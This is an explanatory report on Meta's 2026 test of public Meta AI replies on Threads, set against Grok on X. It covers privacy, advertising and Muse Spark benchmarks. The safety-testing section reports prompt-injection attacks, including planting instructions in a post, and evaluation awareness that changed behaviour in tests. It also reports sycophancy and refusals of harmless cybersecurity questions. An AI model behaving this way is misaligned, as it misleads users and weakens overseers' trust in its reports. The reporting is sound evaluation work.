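# Meta's test of public Meta AI replies on Threads

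## The test, and the Grok feature it resembles

On 12 May 2026, Meta began testing a feature that lets users of Threads, its text-based social network, get public answers from Meta AI, its AI assistant. When a user writes the handle @meta.ai in a post or reply, the assistant answers in the same thread. Meta describes the feature as an "early beta" and opened it first to users in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore, according to Engadget's news report *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*

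It is unclear how many people in those countries can use it. *Threads Tests AI Integration, Angers Users*, an article in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, reports that Meta is inviting "a handful of Threads users" but gives no number. The @meta.ai account is visible to everyone on Threads, including people in other countries who cannot use it yet.

Meta's own example of a question is "why are people talking about the World Cup this month?", a request for background where a slightly wrong answer would do little harm. But Engadget pointed out that under seemingly every viral post on X, formerly Twitter, somebody asks the assistant Grok whether the post is true. An assistant has to be much more reliable to answer that question, because it is judging the accuracy of a stranger's post in front of that stranger and everyone else in the thread.

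### Threads and Meta AI

Meta launched Threads in July 2023 as a competitor to X. As on X, people write short posts, and others reply to the posts and to each other's replies. The latest figure is 500 million monthly users, from Meta's June announcement, *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). In February, Digital Watch's *Threads users can now personalise algorithms with Dear Algo feature* still gave the figure as 400 million. Social Media Today put X at about 550 million in May 2026, citing the prospectus of X's parent company, SpaceX.

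Monthly totals include people who open the app only once a month, so daily use would be a better guide to how many people might see an AI reply. Meta gives no current daily number for Threads. The last one it disclosed was 150 million, according to The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users*. None of these figures separates out the five test countries.

Meta AI is the assistant built into Meta's apps, where it appears in search bars, group chats and posts. It runs on Muse Spark, a large language model (LLM) that Meta released in April 2026. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to what it is given. It composes each answer afresh and can write false statements as fluently as true ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as "small and fast by design" and the first of a series, with larger versions to follow.

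Most people who have used Meta AI have used it in private. On 12 May, Meta announced a second test, called "side chat", in which somebody in a group conversation taps the Meta AI icon and gets an answer based on what the group is discussing. Only the person who asked sees the answer. Mentioning @meta.ai does nearly the same job, adding what Meta calls "context" to a conversation among people, but the answer also reaches people who never asked for it, including the author of the post and whoever scrolls past later. An error in a thread can therefore mislead many people instead of one, although somebody who knows better can also see it and object.

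For about a year, X was the main place to watch an AI assistant work in public. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of Grok's first months in X's threads, treated X as structurally different from other networks for this reason. It used Meta AI on Instagram as its example of the usual arrangement, in which the assistant replies privately. The study came out in May 2026, the same month Meta's assistant began replying publicly on Threads.

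### Grok on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its assistant Grok in November 2023 and opened it to all non-paying users of X in December 2024, as the German broadcaster DW reported. In March 2025, X users became able to question Grok for free from inside a thread, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Bobek and colleagues date this integration to 7 March 2025, the day their data begins.

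A user can reply to a post with "@grok" and a question, and Grok posts its answer beneath that reply. A user can also tag Grok at the start of a new post. Both kinds of exchange are public, so researchers can collect the post, the question, the answer and the time of each. This is why so much more evidence exists about Grok than about Meta's test. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers at times of high demand, a restriction that did not apply when they gathered their data in January and February 2026.

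"@grok is this true?" has become a stock phrase on X. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in early 2026 that it was the most common message to Grok in the six months after the integration, and that 447,083 posts had tagged Grok to ask for a fact-check of another post. Both findings come from *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), which also counts requests with other wordings and requests to Perplexity, a second AI company whose bot X users can tag. The paper's total differs by source, probably because it changed between drafts. Indicator gave it as almost 1.4 million requests, Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275, and the paper's abstract has 1,671,841 for February to September 2025.

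Renault and colleagues found that fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, so most people who tag an assistant want something else from it. Some people who ask "is this true?" aren't asking sincerely. Wack and Warren came across users who tagged Grok to mock the person who wrote a post, and the assistant answers these questions as well as sincere ones.

Researchers often compare Grok with Community Notes, which X already used to correct posts before Grok joined its threads. Volunteers write short notes on posts and rate one another's work. The writer of a note marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources. Other volunteers then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X scores notes by whether people with differing rating histories agree on them, so a note that pleases only one camp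 should fail however many votes it gets. If enough differing raters find a note helpful, X displays it to everyone beneath the post. Wack and Warren explain in detail that only notes calling a post misleading can be displayed this way. Volunteers can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but only other raters will see them, so a reader who doubts a true post can get confirmation from Grok but not from a displayed note. X stopped giving such notes any status in March 2022, after observing that raters often found them unnecessary. When it resumed later that year, it still withheld the "helpful" status required for display. X's documentation mentions a plan to change this.

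Grok may also be drawing people away from the volunteers behind Community Notes. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by Indicator, projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch and compared the projection with what happened. Requests for notes, notes written, ratings and the number of contributors all fell in the three months after the launch. Three months is a short baseline, and the comparison cannot separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed on X in the spring of 2025. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes but said their data could not establish Grok as the cause. If people are using Grok instead of Community Notes, the accuracy of a public assistant matters more than it would if they used both.

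### The test since May

The public record of Meta's test is short:

- **8 April 2026.** Meta releases Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on its website, and promises it for WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its AI glasses within weeks. Threads is not on that list.
- **12 May 2026.** Meta adds Threads to the places where Muse Spark is arriving and begins the test of @meta.ai mentions in the five countries.
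- **27 July 2026.** Meta begins rolling out private chats with Meta AI to Threads users worldwide. The public test is still running, and users can mute the account but not block it, as Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* reported.
- **29 July 2026.** Сизов (2026), in *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях*, on the Ukrainian site Internetua, relays Meta's statement that it is still testing the public version in several markets and is considering feedback before it widens access.

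The report of 29 July is the latest dated account of the public test's status. As far as is publicly known, Meta had not expanded, changed or ended the test by early December 2026. It may have changed or ended it without an announcement, as companies often do with small trials.

Since the July rollout, Threads users can send a post, image, link or video to Meta AI in a private message and ask follow-up questions there. Meta said it was responding to people who wanted context from the assistant without sharing their conversations publicly. Someone who only wants to know whether a post is true no longer needs to ask in public. People who still tag @meta.ai in a thread may do so out of convenience, or because they want others there to see the answer. The second motive brings the feature closer to how people use Grok in arguments on X.

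Meta's attention has since moved to larger products. When the company published its third-quarter results on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pointed to Muse, a personal AI agent launched in August, with more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada, and to Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's "first frontier model". The Associated Press report on those results, Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, does not mention the Threads test. It is unclear whether @meta.ai still runs on Muse Spark or has moved to a newer model, so tests of Muse Spark may describe the assistant as it was in May better than as it is now.

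Grok is the nearest comparison, but an imperfect one, because xAI gave it a deliberately humorous persona, it runs on a different model, and it answers a different public. Language is another difference. Renault and colleagues studied requests in English, and Wack and Warren searched for English phrases, but most people in Mexico and Argentina speak Spanish, and the main languages of Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are Arabic and Malay. Of the three studies, only the one by Bobek and colleagues included Grok's replies in every language.

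Nearly seven months after the launch, Meta has published no results from the test, such as a count of mentions, a sample of questions or an error rate. Without them, it is unclear how much anyone can know about the feature's performance.

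## What Meta says about how the replies work

In its newsroom post of 12 May, Meta said only that it was testing "@meta.ai mentions in Threads posts and replies". Most other details come from reporters who quoted or paraphrased the company. Meta's general help pages and policies for its assistant fill some of the gaps, but they are not specific to Threads, so applying them to public replies takes some guesswork. In this section, "documented" means that Meta has published a step in the process, "reported" means that a journalist got it from Meta, and "inferred" means that it only follows from how Meta AI works elsewhere.

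### One question, from tag to answer

Meta's sample question is "why are people talking about the World Cup this month?" Suppose someone in Mexico City posts it on 12 May, the first day of the test, with @meta.ai before the question.

Social Media Today quotes Meta telling people in the test countries that they can tag Meta AI in a post or reply if "your account is public". Meta gave no reason for this requirement. One plausible reason is that only approved followers can see a private account's posts, and a public answer would show everyone else roughly what the question was.

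Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, announced the test as a way to "get context on a Threads conversation", according to Whatschat's *Meta AI Integration on Threads Sparks Debate*, a rewrite of a Fast Company report. To do that, the assistant must receive at least part of the conversation, presumably the post above the mention. Meta has not said whether the assistant also receives earlier posts, other people's replies, pictures or the pages behind links. The company has been more specific about side chats, which draw on the group's discussion, and private chats, which accept images and links.

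None of this matters much for the World Cup question, which makes sense without the thread. But "Is this true?" can't be understood on its own, and if the claim is in a photograph or a linked article, an assistant that reads only the post's text doesn't have the claim it is supposed to judge.

The World Cup question does depend on the date, so a good answer needs current information. The tournament opened on 11 June 2026, so on 12 May "this month" meant the month before it, when people were presumably discussing squads, tickets and travel. An LLM answering only from its training text, which ends at an earlier date, could easily describe matches that nobody had played yet.

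Meta has not said whether replies on Threads draw on public posts, the wider web or both, so where the assistant gets that information also has to be inferred. It may use public posts on Meta's own networks. When Meta described its Meta AI app in April, it said people could ask what others were "buzzing about" and get an answer "pulled from content and community posts". It also expected Muse Spark to lead to features that cite what people share on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. The assistant may also rely on outside partners. Meta explains on a general help page that when its AI cannot answer a query, the company shares the message with "select partners", along with general information such as the person's region. These partners may well include search engines.

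Public posts are a good source for the World Cup question, which asks what people are talking about, but a much worse one for checking a claim, because a rumour that thousands of people have repeated would look well supported.

Meta says on the same help page that it uses a person's location, age, gender and interests to personalise what its AI tells them, which might make an answer more useful in a private chat. Meta may switch personalisation off for public replies, but it has not said so. If it doesn't, everyone else in a thread would be reading an answer written for the person who asked. The asker in Mexico City might get a reply about Mexico's preparations as a host, while the same question from Buenos Aires might produce one about Argentina defending its title.

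The language of the answer also has to be inferred. The assistant most likely answers in the language of the question, as LLM assistants usually do. Meta says that people can switch languages mid-conversation when they talk to the Meta AI app, which suggests that the model can handle the switch. It is less clear which language the assistant would use if somebody asked in English about a Malay post in a thread whose readers mostly use Malay.

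EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies*, a briefing for marketers, says the answer then appears as a public reply from the @meta.ai account. Social Media Today adds that the answers are text-only for now and that anybody in the app can view them through the @meta.ai profile. Users can hide the assistant's replies to their own posts.

People who don't use Threads may also be able to see the replies. According to an Instagram help page, a reply on Threads also appears in the replies tab of the profile that wrote it, and anyone "on or off Threads" can see a public profile's replies. If @meta.ai follows these rules, its profile is a running log of its answers. An outside researcher could sample from that log without Meta's cooperation, but would have to find the question and original post for each answer, and would miss anything that Meta or a user had deleted.

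### Four forms of Meta AI around Threads

News reports often use "Meta AI on Threads" for several different things, and the audience for an answer depends on which one they mean.

| Form | What starts it | Who sees the answer | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a mention | A user tags @meta.ai in a post or reply | Anyone on Threads | Tagging works in the five test countries |
| Meta AI's own post | No user asks for it | People in the test countries can see these posts, and anyone on Threads can open the account | The @meta.ai account |
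| Private chat | A user messages Meta AI | Only that user | Threads worldwide, since the July rollout |
| Side chat | A member of a group chat taps the Meta AI icon | Only that member | A test in WhatsApp and other Meta apps |

The reports are least clear about Meta AI's own posts. The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) reports that in the five countries the assistant "posts its own content" as well as answering tags, and Engadget's July report also separates the two. Europa Press' *El asistente Meta AI se incorpora a los mensajes directos de Threads* (2026), published a day later, describes Meta AI's presence in the public feed only as answers to people's questions. The account has published at least one post of its own, the introduction that drew angry replies on the first day. But none of these reports describes what else it posts about or how often,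 and some of what readers call its posts may be replies that Threads has recommended to them.

Whether a user asked for a post affects how anyone would judge the assistant's accuracy. When it replies to a mention, a person has chosen the topic, and other readers can compare the answer with the question. If it posted unprompted, Meta or its software would choose the topic, which would be closer to publishing. Evidence about Grok's replies would then be a poor guide to Meta AI's accuracy, because users request those replies.

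Side chats are also easy to confuse with mentions of Meta AI in Messenger group chats. According to a Messenger help page, people can type @Meta AI in an existing group chat to ask it a question or have it tell a joke. The whole group can see the request, and presumably the answer, unlike in a side chat.

"Private" here means private from other users. Meta clarified in a November 2025 update to *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it may train its AI on messages people choose to share with its AI features. Someone who asks Meta AI about a friend's message may be giving Meta the friend's words as well as their own.

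### What Meta hopes to gain

Hayes explained the feature by saying that conversations on Threads move fast and "a lot of people want to look things up before jumping in". Roya News' *Meta tests new feature on Threads amid user complaints* (2026) reports that the feature also lets people get explanations and recommendations without leaving the platform. In July, Meta said its private chats give people more flexibility in how they use the assistant.

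Meta's other examples are as simple as the World Cup question. People can ask where to stream a film or how to cook a dish that somebody has posted. According to Whatschat, the account invites people to tag it for "context, closure, or comedy". But Roya News says people can also ask about breaking news, and the facts are often still uncertain when people start asking.

A feature that keeps people in the app also has commercial value. EMARKETER believes Meta wants Threads to compete directly with X as an "information network", where people go to find out what is happening. X already had an assistant in its threads, so people moving between the two networks might expect Threads to have one too.

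Meta is also competing with companies that have no social network like Threads. Hall, in *Meta AI app enhanced with new features using Muse Spark*, noted on 12 May that the Meta AI app was the fourth most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, where it competes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone puzzled by a post can copy it into any of those apps, but tagging @meta.ai takes less effort, and every public answer advertises the assistant to people who have never opened it. Meta has not given this as a reason for the test, but someone at the company has probably thought of it.

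EMARKETER also expects advertisers to benefit, because questions to the assistant could show what people want at that moment, information that advertisers call an intent signal. A person who asks where to buy the shoes in a photo is a better prospect than one who only liked the photo. EMARKETER also advises brands to post clear and consistent product information, on the theory that an active presence gives Meta AI more material for its answers.

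These are forecasts by marketing analysts, and the piece contains no data from the test. The advice to brands also assumes that the assistant uses public posts when it answers a mention, which Meta has not confirmed. If the assistant does use them, companies would have a reason to write posts for it to repeat, and a person asking for a recommendation might get advertising copy without knowing it.

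### Whether the advertising policy covers public mentions

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to choose some of the content and advertisements it shows them. In Meta's (2025) example, somebody who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta announced the change seven months before the Threads test, using voice chats and text exchanges with the assistant as examples. It is unclear from the announcement whether publicly tagging Meta AI counts as an interaction.

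Meta's privacy policy strongly suggests that the company may use people's interactions with Meta AI on Threads to personalise ads. Instagram's help page states that Meta processes information about a Threads profile under its main privacy policy and a supplement for Threads. ConductAtlas' *Meta Privacy Policy Supplemental Incorporation*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, describes the same arrangement. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists "Interactions with AI at Meta and related metadata" among the information the company may use to personalise ads. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, "AI at Meta" is Meta's collective name for the generative AI features across its products.

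Meta's definition of a prompt is just as broad. As quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, it covers questions, messages, media and other information that "you or others share with or send to AI at Meta". Meta does not name public mentions, but a question to @meta.ai fits that description, so they are very likely included.

Whether tagging the assistant counts as an AI interaction may not matter much for ordinary questions. Meta lists posts and comments alongside AI interactions as material for personalising ads, so it could use the World Cup question to show somebody football advertising either way.

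It could matter more for sensitive subjects. Meta says that when people have conversations with Meta AI about their religious or political views, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, the company does not use those topics to show them ads. A tagged question on Threads is arguably a conversation with Meta AI, but it is also a public post, and Meta has not said whether the promise still applies when it treats the same words as a post. The policy also has a wider rule against showing ads based on "information with special protections" that people choose to provide. It is hard to say whether someone who asks if a minister's claim is true has provided a political view.

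The policy also covers people who never tag the assistant. Naidu (2025) points out in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta collects what other people tell its AI about a user. When somebody tags @meta.ai under a post, the post may become part of that exchange even though its author had no say. Meta could already use the post, but the tag might also give it the question and whatever the asker says about the author.

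A revision in July 2026 kept this broad approach. ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Capabilities and AI Personalization* (2026) quotes new language on AI that performs actions for people. The accompanying description of interactions still includes content and messages that "you or others exchange with these features". The quoted passage is about personalising Meta's AI features, so the December text remains the clearer guide to advertising.

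Meta introduced the advertising change in "most regions" without naming them in its announcement, so the change probably covers all five test countries, but this is unconfirmed. Meta's promises about Threads have also varied with how people sign up. *Threads expands profile creation beyond Instagram users* (Wheeler, 2025) describes a policy update for people who join with an email address or phone number. Meta promised not to use their Instagram accounts, if they had any, to personalise Threads for them, including the ads. The text lists Meta's Irish company as the provider of Threads, so it may not apply in the test countries.

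Gizmodo reports that 36 privacy, consumer protection and civil rights organisations that oppose the whole policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate it in October 2025, objecting that Meta offered no way to opt out. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that the policy probably adds to Meta's financial incentive to keep people chatting. That concern applies more to long private conversations than to a single answer in a thread, so it became more relevant to Threads when private chats rolled out in July.

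### What Meta has not disclosed

Several basic facts about the test are missing from Meta's newsroom post, the statements that reporters have quoted and the policies described above:

- **The choice of countries.** Meta has named the five countries but not explained why it chose them. They cover several languages and regions, which would be useful in a test, but so would many other combinations.
- **The size of the test.** Meta has not said how many people can tag the assistant, how it selected them or how often they do so.
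- **Accuracy.** Besides publishing no error rate, Meta has named no target that the replies must meet, and has not said whether anyone at the company checks a sample of them.
- **Sources.** It is unclear which sources the assistant prefers when they conflict. EMARKETER suggests that people could ask for links to brands, so answers may be able to contain links, but Meta has not said whether the assistant links to its evidence when it answers a factual question.
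- **Corrections.** Meta has not explained what it does when a public reply turns out to be wrong. It could delete the reply, edit it or post a correction, and only the last would be likely to reach people who had already read the error.
- **The assistant's own posts.** Meta has not said who or what chooses their subjects, or whether a person reviews them before they appear.

Meta has partly disclosed its criteria for expanding the test. Hayes said at the launch that it would "expand over time", and Europa Press reported in July that Meta was collecting users' opinions to help design a wider rollout. But Meta has given no date or threshold. Users' opinions are also a weak test of accuracy, because a person who asks whether a post is true usually doesn't know the answer and may be satisfied with a wrong reply if it is quick and confident.

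## What tests of Muse Spark show

Meta has published far more about the model behind the replies than about the replies themselves. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit the company created in 2025, released Muse Spark, its first model, in April (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta and outside evaluators have since tested it and its successors on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The results don't come from Threads, but some measure things that matter in a public reply, such as how often the model invents an answer.

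### Speed and reasoning

Muse Spark began as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) explained that Meta kept its design and code private, which it had not done with its earlier Llama models. Until July, outsiders could test Muse Spark only through Meta's products or with Meta's permission.

Muse Spark is also a reasoning model that can work through intermediate steps before it answers. More steps usually help with hard questions, but they take time and computing power. Meta trained the model to get answers right and penalised it for thinking too long. On some tests, including a set of competition maths problems, it first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems in far fewer steps.

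Meta gave Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, early access to Muse Spark, and the company saw the effect of this training in its tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), the model used 58 million tokens, the word fragments that an LLM writes, to complete the tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million.

Meta AI has an Instant mode, the default in its chat interface, and a slower Thinking mode. In a third mode, Contemplating, several copies of the model reason in parallel. Meta reported that Contemplating scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, while Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for the standard model. Some of that gap may come from differences in how Meta and Artificial Analysis ran the exam.

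Someone who tags an assistant in a fast-moving thread probably wants an answer within about a minute, which leaves the model some time to reason. Artificial Analysis found that version 1.1 of Muse Spark took about 21 seconds to produce the first word of its answer and then wrote about 114 tokens a second, so a short reply would be finished almost immediately after it began. Searching the web would add to this time. Cost may limit reasoning more than time does, because Meta pays for the reasoning whenever someone tags the assistant.

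Meta has not said which mode it uses on Threads. It ran its launch benchmarks at the highest reasoning effort, according to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, so if Threads uses Instant mode, many of the published scores probably overstate the quality of the replies. In Meta's tests, the assistant wrongly refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions in Instant mode and 17.6% in Thinking mode. A user who asks about a data breach in the news could plausibly get such a refusal.

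### Which version answers on Threads

Meta does not appear to have said which version of Muse Spark answers on Threads. In May it was presumably the April model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) describes version 1.1 as the updated model powering Meta AI, so @meta.ai most likely switched to it along with the rest of the assistant.

It is harder to tell which version wrote replies after July. Version 1.2 followed in early August, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced another version on 2 September for outside developers and for Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. Either could have reached Threads without an announcement. For now, scores for 1.1 are the best guide to replies written since July, and scores for the April model are the best guide to replies from the first two months of the test.

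Meta's personal agent, Muse, shares its name with the Muse models but is a separate product from the Threads account. It asks for access to email, calendars, shopping accounts and health data, according to Chen's *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (2026). In November, Montana's attorney general opened a multistate privacy investigation into the agent and gave Meta 30 days to respond, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

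Muse Wonder is a separate, larger model that Meta released on 12 October and plans to use in the agent, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Its scores are a poor guide to what people see on Threads.

### General ability

Scores from outside testers are especially useful for Meta's models. Fortune (2026) reported that critics accused the company in April 2025 of training an earlier model on test questions, which a former Meta executive denied.

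The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work into one score. In April, Muse Spark scored 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was ahead of xAI's Grok 4.20.

Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times, so scores from different months aren't comparable. The same April model scores 43 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published in July. The most useful comparison is in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published in September, which puts several versions on one scale. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53, 1.2 scored 57, and the generally available version of 1.3 scored 61, level with Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. If the replies still run on 1.1, their model was already well behind the best in September.

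The strongest form of Muse Spark 1.3 came closer to its rivals, scoring 48 on a later revision of the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark has probably fallen further behind since then, because newer models have appeared, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the index in November.

Still, Muse Spark and Grok have been close on this index all year, so it would be hard to dismiss Grok's mistakes on X as irrelevant to Threads on the grounds that Muse Spark is a much better model.

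### Factual questions

A model's general ability matters less for public replies than its factual knowledge and whether it indicates when it lacks an answer. SimpleQA Verified tests factual knowledge with short questions that each have one agreed answer. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Muse Spark scored 70.8 out of 100, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.0 but far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.0 and GPT-5.4 at 47.8.

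The April model was much worse at declining questions it could not answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and applies no penalty when a model declines to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer instead of doing something else, such as declining. The last column below combines the other two figures to estimate the share of all questions that got a wrong answer.

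| Version | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | 45% | 73% | about 40% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 41% | 38% | about 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 38% | 28% | about 17% |

The questions are hard, so the result does not imply that two in five replies on Threads were wrong in May. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) notes that the improvement came from the model declining to answer when unsure. The model did not learn more facts, and its share of correct answers fell. This is arguably the right trade-off for an assistant that replies in public, since "I can't confirm this" misleads fewer people than a confident mistake. Grok 4.5, by contrast, gave more correct answers than its predecessor but had a higher hallucination rate.

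Meta's own tests show a similar improvement in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error (zero is perfect) fell from 50.3 for the April model to 23.4 for version 1.1. Calibration affects whether a doubtful answer comes with a warning.

Artificial Analysis ranked the April model second among the models it had tested at answering questions about images. In a different test, testers asked models about charts they had removed. Muse Spark answered as if it could see the charts 35.0% of the time, the lowest rate among the models Meta compared. If @meta.ai receives only the text of a post with a picture, it may sometimes describe the picture anyway.

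### Meta's safety testing

Meta assesses its most capable models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It updated the framework on the day it released Muse Spark. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning an AI system escaping human oversight. Meta rates a model "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of these areas.

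Before Meta added safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached that level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with the safeguards in place. With them, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of one set of hazardous biology questions, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Version 1.1 was much better at hacking, and Meta could not rule out a "high" rating for hacking risk before safeguards.

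These tests are serious but have little to do with whether a reply about a politician is correct. Some of Meta's smaller tests are more relevant.

One of Meta's internal tests measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The April version of Muse Spark was sycophantic in 62.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4 and 51.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was lower, at 50.1%, for Meta AI in Thinking mode with the company's instructions and safeguards added. In July, Meta reported 49.2% for version 1.1 and 32.4% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8. People in arguments often ask leading questions, such as "this is fake, isn't it?", and a sycophantic assistant would give each side the answer it wanted.

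In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, hoping that the model follows them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in the material an AI agent works with, attacks on the April model succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with at most 3.0% for its three rivals. Meta called these tests a baseline for the future, because Meta AI users could not yet connect outside tools for an attacker to exploit.

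An attacker needs no tools to try prompt injection on Threads. Anybody can write a post that tells the assistant to call the post true, then wait for somebody to tag @meta.ai underneath. The damage would presumably be a false or offensive reply, which is less serious than stolen data but would be public. Version 1.1 cut the success rate of such attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark to 0.7%, so the risk was probably greatest in the first two months of the test.

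Meta also tested whether the model reveals personal information where it shouldn't. On the CIMemories benchmark, it revealed 78.3% of personal details in at least one inappropriate setting. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, at 82.9%, while GPT-5.4 revealed only 5.1%. This is a worst-case measure, and Meta noted that the kind of use it simulates did not yet apply to Meta AI. Such leaks would matter on Threads if Meta personalises public replies, because a reply could show everyone a personal detail about the person asking.

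Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested a near-release version of Muse Spark. It found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified test scenarios as "alignment traps" and said it should behave honestly because it was being tested. That makes good results on honesty tests harder to trust.

In a follow-up, Meta found signs that Muse Spark's awareness of being tested had changed its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. The model said it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. An outside audit of @meta.ai would therefore do better with questions that look like ordinary mentions than with questions copied from a benchmark.

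### From a benchmark to a thread

Scoring a benchmark requires questions with known answers, but many claims that people argue about on Threads have no agreed answer yet. Two hours after an explosion, the best reply to "is this true?" might separate what officials have confirmed from what people are guessing, and say that the rest is unknown. AA-Omniscience comes closest to rewarding such a reply because it lets a model decline to answer, but its questions still have answers that somebody could look up.

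An assistant that can see a post still has to work out which part "this" refers to, because a post may contain a true statistic, a false explanation and a joke. When Meta tested the April model on inferring what people meant by ambiguous requests, the model scored 71.2%, about the same as its rivals. The test did not include a thread with several people talking at once.

The factual tests above are also limited to English, while many people in the test countries will ask questions in other languages. Meta says it checked whether Meta AI follows its content safety policies in a range of languages, but it published no figures. Those checks also concern harmful material, so they don't show whether Meta AI can, for example, explain a Malaysian election law correctly in Malay.

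No benchmark of Muse Spark alone can fully test @meta.ai. Meta ran many of its behaviour tests on the bare model with minimal instructions. The assistant that people use has other instructions, tools and safeguards, which Meta warns it may update frequently. With a good search tool, its replies could be considerably more accurate than tests of the model's memory suggest. Meta promised further safety reports if it used the model in "substantially different contexts". Public arguments among strangers are arguably such a context, but Meta is not known to have published a report for Threads.

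Researchers can now test the model on this kind of material themselves. On 15 October, Meta released a downloadable version, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It is large, with 816 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it can run on two high-end desktop computers. A university team could give it real threads in Malay or Arabic, add misleading posts and hidden instructions, and have local fact-checkers grade the answers. This version would lack whatever instructions and search tools Meta uses on Threads, and Meta gave it extra safety training, so its answers could differ from those @meta.ai posts.

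## User reaction to an account that cannot be blocked

Meta has published nothing about what users think of the replies, so the best-documented reaction to the test is the protest during its first two days. Most of the people who complained could not tag the assistant themselves and wanted a way to get rid of it.

### The protest of 12 and 13 May

Within hours of Meta's announcement, people had found that the menu on the @meta.ai profile lacked the block option Threads normally offers. They filled the replies to the account's first post with complaints. MediaPost quoted one user: "Give us the ability to block you, you cowards!" Another threatened to uninstall the app unless a block option appeared. In *Meta won’t let you block its AI account on Threads*, Peters of The Verge reported more angry replies under posts from the main Threads account and from Connor Hayes, the head of Threads.

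Some users tried to block the account by reporting it for spam, which typically ends with an offer to block the reported account. According to Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*, some people accepted the offer but then found that the block had not taken effect. Karissa Bell, who wrote the article, tried the same method and was never offered a block. Peters adds that users who did see a block option reported errors when they used it. These experiences differ, perhaps because Threads was showing different menus to different people, but neither writer describes a block that worked.

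Threads soon listed "Users cannot block Meta AI" as its top trend, with more than a million posts by the platform's own count. By the time Peters published his article, Bell could no longer see the trend, and Peters couldn't see it either. This is weak evidence that Meta removed it, because trends fade and may differ from one user to another.

The account's first post also seems to have received a community note. According to Whatschat, the note warned that the AI had a rating of "extremely harmful, including inaccurate information". One user shared a screenshot of it with the comment "Holy community note lol."

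Meta's Community Notes system, like X's, requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta's *Community Notes* states that volunteers can attach notes to posts by Meta itself and that each note must link to a source. Because the note required this agreement, it is somewhat better evidence of broad distrust than the trend.

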